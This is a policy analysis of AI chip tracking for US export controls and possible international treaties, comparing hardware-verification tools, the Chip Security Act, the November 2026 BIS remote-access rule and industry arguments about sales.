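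The one-year estimate depends partly on who would do the work. BIS could do the checks itself, make them a condition of export, or accredit private auditors. IAPS thinks BIS could not do much more alone, even if Congress approved the $450 million the administration requested for fiscal 2027. IAPS therefore prefers methods that use existing technology and private companies' staff.

CNAS (2025) had already recommended a similar combination in June. BIS would require a notification whenever a controlled chip was exported, re-exported or transferred to a new owner, and chip designers would add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. Officials would know from the notifications which chips to expect, which would help with chips that never reply.

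### Ratings for 20 hardware mechanisms

In April 2026, Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware by technical readiness. Some would monitor chips, others would verify claims about them, and the rest would enforce rules. Ansari adapted a scale that engineers use for new technology and based the ratings on published research rather than new experiments. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Some mechanisms appear twice because they have an easy and a difficult version.

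| Rating | Meaning | Examples relevant to tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Physical inspection; cloud billing records; electricity monitoring; analysis of trade data |
| Near-term | Engineering work needed, but no basic research | Chip registry; software for signal timing; identity checks on cloud customers |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip meters; proof of how a model was trained; FlexHEG |
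| Speculative | An idea without a clear route to a product | Training runs that start only when several parties approve them cryptographically |

These ratings measure readiness, not usefulness. Electricity monitoring is in the highest category because data centres already have meters. Yet when Ansari wrote, no published study had shown how often such monitoring would mistake other work for AI training. Signal timing is in a lower category but gives much better evidence of where a chip is.

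A single rating can also cover very different versions of a tool. BIS officers already visit data centres and check serial numbers, which justifies the top rating for physical inspection. But Ansari cites Brundage and colleagues, who describe a far more demanding audit, with short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. They consider audits at that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". A treaty between rivals might need audits almost that demanding.

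The "near-term" rating for signal timing is probably already too low for customers who cooperate. A working prototype is enough for the top category, and developers have built one for the H100. Nvidia has since put location checks into a product. The rating is still reasonable for a system that has to catch people trying to deceive it.

### Where the ratings clash

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, gives a fourth set of ratings, which estimate how long each tool would take to develop for use in a treaty. The paper's cover is dated November 2024, but it appeared online in June 2025.

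| Tool | CSET | IAPS | Ansari | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Meets all four criteria | About a year | Currently deployable | Under a year for checking chip numbers and identities |
| Video inspection | Falls short on security | About a year | – | – |
| Signal timing | Meets all four criteria | About a year | Near-term | 2–4 years |
| Chip registry | – | – | Near-term | Under a year |
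| Customer checks | – | About a year | Near-term | – |

The four sources agree most about physical inspections, which need no new technology. They differ most about signal timing, mainly because Scher and Thiergart expect the opponent to be a state with billions of dollars to spend on deception, while IAPS and CSET are concerned with smugglers.

The estimate of two to four years dates from November 2024, which puts the end point between November 2026 and November 2028. Part of the apparent gap with IAPS's 2026 estimate is therefore the time that has passed. The rest comes mainly from the extra security needed against a state.

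Ansari divides attackers into three groups. Commercial companies would mostly look for weaknesses in software, which manufacturers can address with protections that many chips already have. Well-funded criminal or other private groups might also attack some chips physically. States could take chips apart in specialised laboratories, but even they would struggle to do this to thousands of chips. States could do more damage by planting a weakness during design or manufacture, because it would affect every chip in the production run.

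For a treaty, Ansari therefore recommends hardware that reveals tampering rather than hardware that nobody can tamper with. A state might still alter its chips, but inspectors could later detect the tampering. This standard is easier to meet, but it works only if the state lets inspectors examine the chips.

The registry ratings differ in the opposite direction. Scher and Thiergart think a registry could be ready in under a year, sooner than signal timing, while Ansari puts both in the "near-term" category. Scher and Thiergart's registry relies on declarations by data-centre operators, so it needs no new hardware. Ansari also discusses giving each chip a hard-to-forge identity, which would let a registry detect copied identities but needs more research.

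Agreement among these four sources is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate tests would be. Ansari and the treaty study both rely on the 2024 IAPS study for much of their discussion of signal timing, and both cite Shavit on registries. CSET's assessment is a more independent check on the IAPS proposal, but it is also a judgement about how the tools should perform. None of the four has tested a complete system against smugglers.

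### Verifying an international agreement

A treaty on AI development requires more from the tools than export controls do, because each side needs assurance that the other has no secret project large enough to matter. Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should make a violation several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long.

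That standard is hard to meet by counting chips alone. Suppose that 100,000 chips could complete a prohibited run in 30 days. To make the run take 100 times as long, or more than eight years, inspectors would have to limit hidden chips to 1,000. If the world had 15 million AI chips, that would be less than 0.007% of them. Inspectors checking chips at random would need about 45,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding even one missing chip, and only if the hidden chips had once been on their list.

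Scher and Thiergart therefore want governments to combine tools. Their most immediate plan relies on people more than technology:

1. Each country declares the data centres that hold AI chips, and counts and identifies the chips in them.
2. A central registry records who owns the chips and where they are.
3. Inspectors visit the data centres and look for a random sample of the chips.
4. Cameras and guarded exits prevent anyone from removing chips between visits.

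They rate the registry and checks of chip numbers and identities as highly feasible in under a year. Joint monitoring of the exits could follow within two years. Inspectors already have experience guarding exits through their work in nuclear arms control. Governments could make the work easier by moving chips into fewer buildings. Companies could still own the chips and use them remotely.

Scher and Thiergart's one-year estimate assumes worldwide political support comparable to the American reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Without that, rival governments could spend far more than a year arguing over who would run the registry and which buildings inspectors could enter. The estimate covers only setting up the registry, and finding the millions of chips that already exist would take longer.

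Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might be able to find undeclared chips by searching for secret data centres with more than 50,000 AI chips, but would not rely on this method. At 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days, so a site small enough to escape notice could still complete a very large training run.

Governments would need evidence from other sources too. Whistleblowers and interviews could reveal a secret project without anyone finding its chips first. Scher and Thiergart also suggest tracking the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to advanced AI models or chip production. This could work well for detecting a project that needs many of them, but it would intrude on people's lives far more than a chip registry.

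A treaty would eventually benefit from chips that can report on their own use, but each side would have to trust that the other had not sabotaged them. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* surveys ways to check that a factory made a chip as agreed, and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends that neutral organisations carry out several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the most important chips. Manufacturers would have to give these organisations sensitive production data, and many would resist doing so.

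The treaty study concludes that governments could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to start very soon, although the vast majority of the methods it covers need years of research. Both can be true because inspectors can replace many of the unfinished technologies if governments let them into data centres. If governments refuse, verification has to wait for better hardware, so the main obstacle in the short term is getting their consent.

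IAPS proposes using export controls as a trial for tools that a treaty might later need. This would show how often honest owners fail a check and how much each investigation costs. It would provide less evidence of whether the tools could withstand a state's attempts to defeat them, because smugglers have fewer resources than states and usually cannot redesign a chip or its factory.

### Older chips and chips made elsewhere

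No tool that relies on a chip feature covers older chips that lack it. Nvidia's attestation service, for example, does not cover the H100 or H200.

Governments could retrofit older chips with FlexHEG enclosures. Scher and Thiergart estimate that development would take one to two years, and that producing and fitting the devices would take another year. But technicians need physical access to each chip, so a retrofit could help keep track of chips whose location is already known but would do little to find missing ones.

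The alternative is to wait for newer chips to replace the older ones. Suppose the world has 15 million H100-equivalents without the necessary features, and manufacturers add 10 million a year with them. If none of the older chips wore out, the new chips would make up 40% of the total after one year and 57% after two, but the 15 million older H100-equivalents would still be there. For a treaty, the number of chips outside the system matters more than their share of the total, because a secret project needs only enough chips for its own training run.

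Export-control officials can accept larger gaps in coverage. Chinese companies want the newest chips for their largest AI models, so a system that applied only to new exports would still cover the chips that matter most. Officials could inspect large sites that hold older chips and ignore the smallest sites.

Chips made outside the system cause a different problem, because the United States can tell Nvidia to add a feature but has no such power over Huawei's factories and customers in China. This hardly matters for smuggling investigations, since Chinese chips don't need to be smuggled into China. But each additional Chinese-made chip reduces what export controls can achieve, even if officials track every American chip perfectly.

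Tang and Tran argue that the decision to sell H200s to China does not appear to have changed the country's plans to replace American technology. Ansari reports wide disagreement about how fast this will happen. One study describes China as "generations behind" in important parts of chipmaking, while another describes its chips as approaching recent Western designs. Ansari also cites a model in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's own chip industry, while very loose ones let buyers get around them.

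A treaty would have to cover both Chinese and American chip production. Shavit proposed monitoring factories and sales of lithography machines, but this would work only while production stays concentrated. Scher and Thiergart warn that advanced AI might help a country develop other ways to make chips.

The parties would also have to agree on which processors to count. Scher and Thiergart suggest starting with the definition in American export controls. Inspectors could save effort by exempting small data centres, but this is becoming riskier as researchers get better at training one model across several sites.

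### The tools and the five questions

The table compares the tools on the five questions governments want to answer. "Strong" means officials could rely on the evidence without simply trusting the owner, and "partial" means the evidence answers some of the question or depends on someone's cooperation. The last row describes designs that are not yet in use.

| Tool | How many? | Where? | Who owns them? | Who uses them? | What for? |
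|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer reports | Strong for new chips | Weak: first delivery only | Partial: first buyer | None | None |
| Chip registry | Partial: registered chips only | Weak: declared location | Partial: weaker after each resale | Weak: declared at most | Weak: declared at most |
| Physical inspection | Strong for the site visited | Strong on the day | Partial: needs company records | Partial: needs customer records | Weak |
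| Signal timing | Partial: chips that reply | Strong for ruling out distant countries | None | None | None |
| Server telemetry | Partial: enrolled chips | Weak without signal timing | None | None | Partial if the operator is honest |
| Customer checks and billing records | Weak | Weak | Partial: the buyer's known owners | Partial: the immediate customer | Weak: declared or inferred |
| Tamper-resistant monitoring hardware | Partial: equipped chips | Potentially strong | None | None | Potentially strong |

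## Laws that require chip tracking

Companies hold most of the evidence these tools need, and many will supply it only if a law or a supplier requires it. Two American measures matter most. The Chip Security Act would make exporters verify that nobody has diverted their chips, but Congress had not passed it by 9 December 2026. A BIS rule on remote access and five high-risk countries has been in force since 19 November 2026.

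### The Chip Security Act in Congress

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July 2025, softens the bill by extending the deadline to one year and changing "outfitted with" to "secured by". The original wording required something built into the chip or installed on it, while the new wording might also allow an inspector's visit.

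A later change to the bill affects what the government would learn. The version that Representative Bill Huizenga submitted in August 2025 still required a mechanism for "location verification" (US House of Representatives, 2025). The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, as Rehman quotes it, instead requires the mechanism to show "whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". Huizenga used the same phrase in an amendment he submitted on 28 June 2026 (US House of Representatives, 2026).

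| Version | Deadline | What the mechanism must verify |
|---|---|---|
| Bill of May 2025 | 180 days | The chip's location |
| Draft of July 2025 | One year | The chip's location |
| Amendment of August 2025 | One year | The chip's location |
| Committee version of March 2026 | One year | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern |
| Amendment of June 2026 | One year | The same |

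The earlier wording would require an exporter to establish where a chip is, while the later wording would require it to establish only that the chip is not in a forbidden place. If someone moved a chip from Malaysia to Indonesia without telling the seller, a check under the earlier wording should reveal the move, but a check under the later wording might not. Signal timing is well suited to the later requirement, but officials might then receive only a pass or a fail for each chip, which is much less useful than a location for keeping a registry up to date.

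By summer the bill's supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence authorisation bill. Congress passes that bill nearly every year, so smaller measures often become law as part of it. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the Senate's version would include the Chip Security Act, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which restricts chip sales, and the MATCH Act, which pressures allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. All three were still candidates for inclusion on 10 November, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026).

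Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed then increased support for the bills. Lawmakers were also concerned about Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved the three bills shortly before Huang's hearing, allowing negotiators to include them.

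House Republicans released the resulting bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US House of Representatives, 2026), on 8 December. The Business Times confirms that the bill includes the Chip Security Act and expected Congress to pass it within days. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. The Senate would also have to pass the bill and the president would have to sign it, so the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law but not yet in force.

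### What exporters would have to do

The March and June versions are the best guide to the duties in the Act, although negotiators may have changed details before December.

The Act applies to "covered integrated circuit products". The bill of May 2025 defined these by the export-control categories for advanced processors and the computers that contain them, mainly 3A090 and 4A090. BIS uses the same two categories in its November rule. The duty begins when someone exports a product, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country, so it doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States. A chip already in a Malaysian data centre would not need a mechanism while its owner kept it there, but a resale might bring it under the Act.

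The March version defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly, as software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic on-site audits or inventories. Rehman counts about four options, any one of which would be enough. Newsroom America groups the options into inspections, company statements and ping-based signals.

The Commerce Secretary would choose among them after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. That choice would largely determine what the Act achieves, because inspections and signal timing would give officials independent evidence, while a company's statement would give them little more than the location declared in a registry.

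CSET's criteria would rule out company statements, but the Act sets a looser standard. The March version requires verification to be reliable "to the maximum extent practicable" and to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. Commerce could therefore require the signal timing that Nvidia already offers, but probably not tamper-resistant hardware that exists only as a design.

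If the president signs the bill in December 2026, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement. At the smuggling rate Epoch AI estimates for 2025, about 280,000 more chips could reach China before then, and many of them would still be useful in 2030. Rehman calls the time limits far too long but points out that Commerce could act sooner.

Exporters would also have to report suspected diversion. The August 2025 version puts this duty on anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export the chips. Under the original bill, an exporter would have to promptly report credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its authorised location, that a different user held it, or that someone had tampered or tried to tamper with it.

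Sellers are well placed to notice these things, for instance when a repair request comes from the wrong country. But an exporter that never checks on its chips may have little to report. The reporting duty is therefore much more useful if Commerce also chooses a mechanism that produces regular evidence.

The original bill also allowed Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and current end user, and to make licence holders supply the information. If this power is still in the final Act, BIS could build a registry of exported chips without a new law.

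### The rule on remote access

Export law did not cover cloud computing until recently. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could therefore rent one in Singapore.

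The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with its interim final rule of November 2026. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which also directed BIS to issue it. The rule already applies, but because it is interim, BIS may revise it after considering public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

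The rule regulates the chip instead of the cloud service:

1. Before sending advanced chips to a data centre abroad, the exporter checks who the data centre's customers are and who owns them.
2. The exporter needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to a company from a listed country. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking.
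3. If the data centre takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export.

The listed countries are those under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, plus Macau. A company also counts as being from a listed country if its ultimate parent is headquartered there, as in the existing rules on chip sales. BIS reviews applications case by case.

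"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that BIS uses to compare chips:

**TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number**

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s. Epoch AI counts one Blackwell chip as 2.2 H100s, so roughly 340 Blackwell chips would also reach the threshold. They would fill fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-GPU systems.

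That is a small fraction of the cluster threshold in President Biden's revoked executive order. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would take about 380 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. A Malaysian neocloud that rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese AI company would be well above this lower threshold, while a small Chinese start-up that rents 50 would be far below it.

Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which share resources and workloads as one system. A provider therefore cannot stay under it by splitting one cluster between neighbouring buildings, but a customer could by renting from several unconnected providers. The rule also applies to American chips inside foreign-made servers, without the exemption that exporters can often use for foreign products with a small share of American content.

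The exemption for commercial recommender systems is harder to police. A Chinese online shop could rent 5,000 GPUs to choose which products its customers see, and the data centre would not need a licence for that use. But the same GPUs could train a language model. Officials would have to rely on the customer's declaration or on workload telemetry that few data centres share.

Data centres that were already serving large Chinese customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face possible restrictions on future exports. Their applications could give BIS its first broad list of such arrangements. But the rule also makes statements about the legality of earlier arrangements, and Morrison Foerster considers those statements contestable. A data centre might therefore hesitate to apply if applying could draw attention to what BIS regards as a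 past violation.

### Five countries and their exceptions

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, unless the exception below applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. The requirement gives BIS the buyer's name before the chips leave, so it can check for shell companies that it might otherwise discover only after the chips have gone.

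BIS could still approve an application that names a false end user. But it would see the false claim before the shipment, and lying on the application is itself an offence. Diversion can also move to countries outside the five, such as India and Vietnam, which both appear in Kondi's trade data.

The exception is for companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in the United States. An American cloud company can send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, as long as the exporter, or whoever later re-exports or transfers the chips, reports the transaction. These reports resemble the seller's entries in a registry. Their value will depend on whether they include serial numbers and whether anyone confirms that the chips arrived.

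The exception applies only to the five-country requirement. The remote-access rule would still apply if the American company rented more than the threshold amount to a Chinese customer. The reports therefore show where American companies say they are building capacity, but not who rents it.

The last part of the November rule makes it harder for some designers to overcome the presumption in BIS's foundry rule that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip. An April 2026 rule described three ways to overcome it, which involve approved designers, approved packaging companies or "authorised" designers (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The November rule removes some of these options for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

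A foundry that cannot overcome the presumption needs a licence before it delivers such a chip to a destination that requires one. BIS can therefore examine the customer and the design before delivery, instead of learning the quantity from a quarterly report. This should help against front companies like those Huawei allegedly used at TSMC, but it does not help find chips after a lawful sale.

| Provision | Who has to act | What BIS receives | Question it helps with |
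|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Exporter, or the data centre if its customers change | Licence application describing the site and the intended use | Who uses the chips |
| Five countries | Exporter, re-exporter or transferor | Licence application before shipment | Who owns them, and the declared location |
| Exception for American companies | Exporter, re-exporter or transferor | Report of the transaction | Who owns them, and the declared location |
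| Foundries | Chip factories and packaging companies | More licence applications, as well as quarterly reports | How many exist, and who designed them |

The remote-access provision adds the most, because neither chip inspections nor signal timing can identify a cloud customer. The rule also requires data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate who owns their customers. Companies generally have to keep export records for five years, so investigators could request records of these checks later even if BIS did not receive them at the time.

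All four provisions still depend mainly on what companies declare. A licence shows what BIS permitted, but a data centre that ignores the licence conditions does not report this to BIS. The rule also does not require routine location checks, which the Chip Security Act would add.

BIS can also withdraw a rule more easily than Congress can repeal a law. The agency never enforced its AI Diffusion Rule, for example, and formally rescinded it in the November rule. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defence bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. If the bill passes, a later administration could not simply drop the requirement.

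### Duties in Malaysia and Singapore

Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required a strategic trade permit for anyone who exports American high-performance AI chips from the country or moves them through it. Malaysia's trade ministry also pointed to an existing rule that exporters must give the authorities at least 30 days' notice before exporting an unlisted item that they know or suspect will be misused.

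American licences record chips entering Malaysia and Malaysian permits record chips leaving, so if the two governments shared their records, they could calculate how many chips should still be in the country and compare the result with a count in the data centres. The permit requirement also gives Malaysian customs officers a reason to stop an undeclared shipment, even if it breaks no other local law.

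In Singapore's best-known case, prosecutors charged the three people suspected of diverting $390 million worth of servers with fraud, for allegedly misleading the suppliers about where the servers would go. Singapore can therefore prosecute someone for a false statement about the end user without a law specific to chips. Such a case may produce detailed evidence about one set of shipments, but it doesn't create a regular record of the chips in the country.

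Other governments may face pressure to add their own tracking requirements. In the November rule, BIS warns that it may downgrade a country's export-control status if the country tolerates evasion, and may temporarily bar the companies involved from receiving exports. Malaysia and Singapore have built large data-centre industries on imported chips, so the warning gives them a strong reason to collect better records.

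### Would tracking cost sales?

The chip industry's main policy objection is that foreign buyers will distrust chips that American law requires someone to track. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association's argument that rushing to mandate "complex, costly, and unproven security features risks undermining global trust" in American chips. The association's members include Nvidia and AMD, which would have to build or pay for the features and would lose money if buyers went elsewhere.

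China's internet regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking when it summoned Nvidia in 2025. This gives industry one clear example of how a government can use a tracking law as a reason to discourage purchases, even before it passes. It is weak evidence of how buyers elsewhere would react. China already faced American restrictions on the best chips and wants to replace American chips with its own, so it had reasons to criticise Nvidia that a Malaysian or Brazilian data centre does not share.

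Buyers who wanted to avoid location checks would also need another supplier. McGuire, whom FDD Action (2026) quotes in support of the Act, said in March that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap would widen to seventeen times by 2027. On those figures, a buyer would need 50,000 Huawei chips to match 10,000 American ones, rising to 170,000 by 2027. FDD Action lobbies for tougher policy towards China, and the 2027 figure is a forecast. Comparing single chips also leaves out price and electricity costs. But even a gap half as large would make it expensive to switch suppliers to avoid a brief location check.

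Nvidia's conduct also weakens the objection. The company now requires neoclouds outside the United States to use its monitoring software, so it must think most of them will accept it. Nvidia may still be right that a legal mandate would alarm customers more than a supplier's condition, because customers could not negotiate with Congress. Nvidia's requirement is too recent to have had a visible effect on sales.

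Supporters argue that tracking could increase exports. Some lawmakers oppose wider sales because they fear that Chinese-owned subsidiaries will divert the chips, and reliable evidence of location could ease that fear. ASF and GeoComply describe the aim as moving from trusting that chips go where they should to "verifying that they do". GeoComply, which has a commercial interest in a mandate, also signed an industry letter in favour of the Act. Dorsey (2026) makes the case for tracking in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, and says of advanced chips that "we have no idea where they go". This is exaggerated, since operators and sellers know where many of the chips are, but officials often can't check what they are told.

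Much of the supporters' evidence concerns smuggling rather than sales. FDD Action (2026) cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Blackwell chips, and argues that BIS cannot keep up with diversion at its current scale. If so, that is a good reason to track chips, but it doesn't show that officials would approve more exports once they could track them.

Two decisions by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offer some support for the claim about approvals. In January 2026 BIS began to consider H200 sales to China case by case, on conditions that include checks on remote users. In November it let American companies ship to the five high-risk countries without a licence if the sellers reported the transactions. In both cases BIS eased access while requiring more information. But the first decision also reflected a political choice to sell to China,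 and the second depends on where the buyer's parent company is based. Neither shows that location data persuaded BIS to approve a sale.

The defence bill combines the Chip Security Act with a ban on selling Blackwell-class chips in China for at least 18 months, so Chinese buyers could not get those chips by agreeing to tracking. Nvidia has reason to oppose such packages, and in 2025 it led a lobbying campaign, with White House backing, that removed another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the annual defence bill.

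The supporters' claim is more plausible in Southeast Asia, where exporters now need licences and BIS has discretion over granting them. Rudometkin's company, which sells servers and has a hub in Malaysia, was willing to adopt Nvidia's tool to get these approvals. This is one seller's view, but the industry association fears losing the trust of companies like this one.

For those markets, the dispute is over how many buyers would leave and how many more licences BIS would grant. Suppose customers in the five countries order 100,000 chips a year and BIS approves 80% of them, for sales of 80,000. If tracking reduced orders by 5%, BIS would have to approve just over 84% of the remaining orders to keep sales at 80,000. Sales would rise to 85,500 if it approved 90%, and fall to 76,000 if it still approved 80%.

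The industry's fear about China has some evidence behind it, but the larger claims about trust and sales in other countries are so far only predictions by organisations, most of which have something to gain from them. BIS could help settle the matter by publishing approval rates and waiting times for applications with and without location checks.
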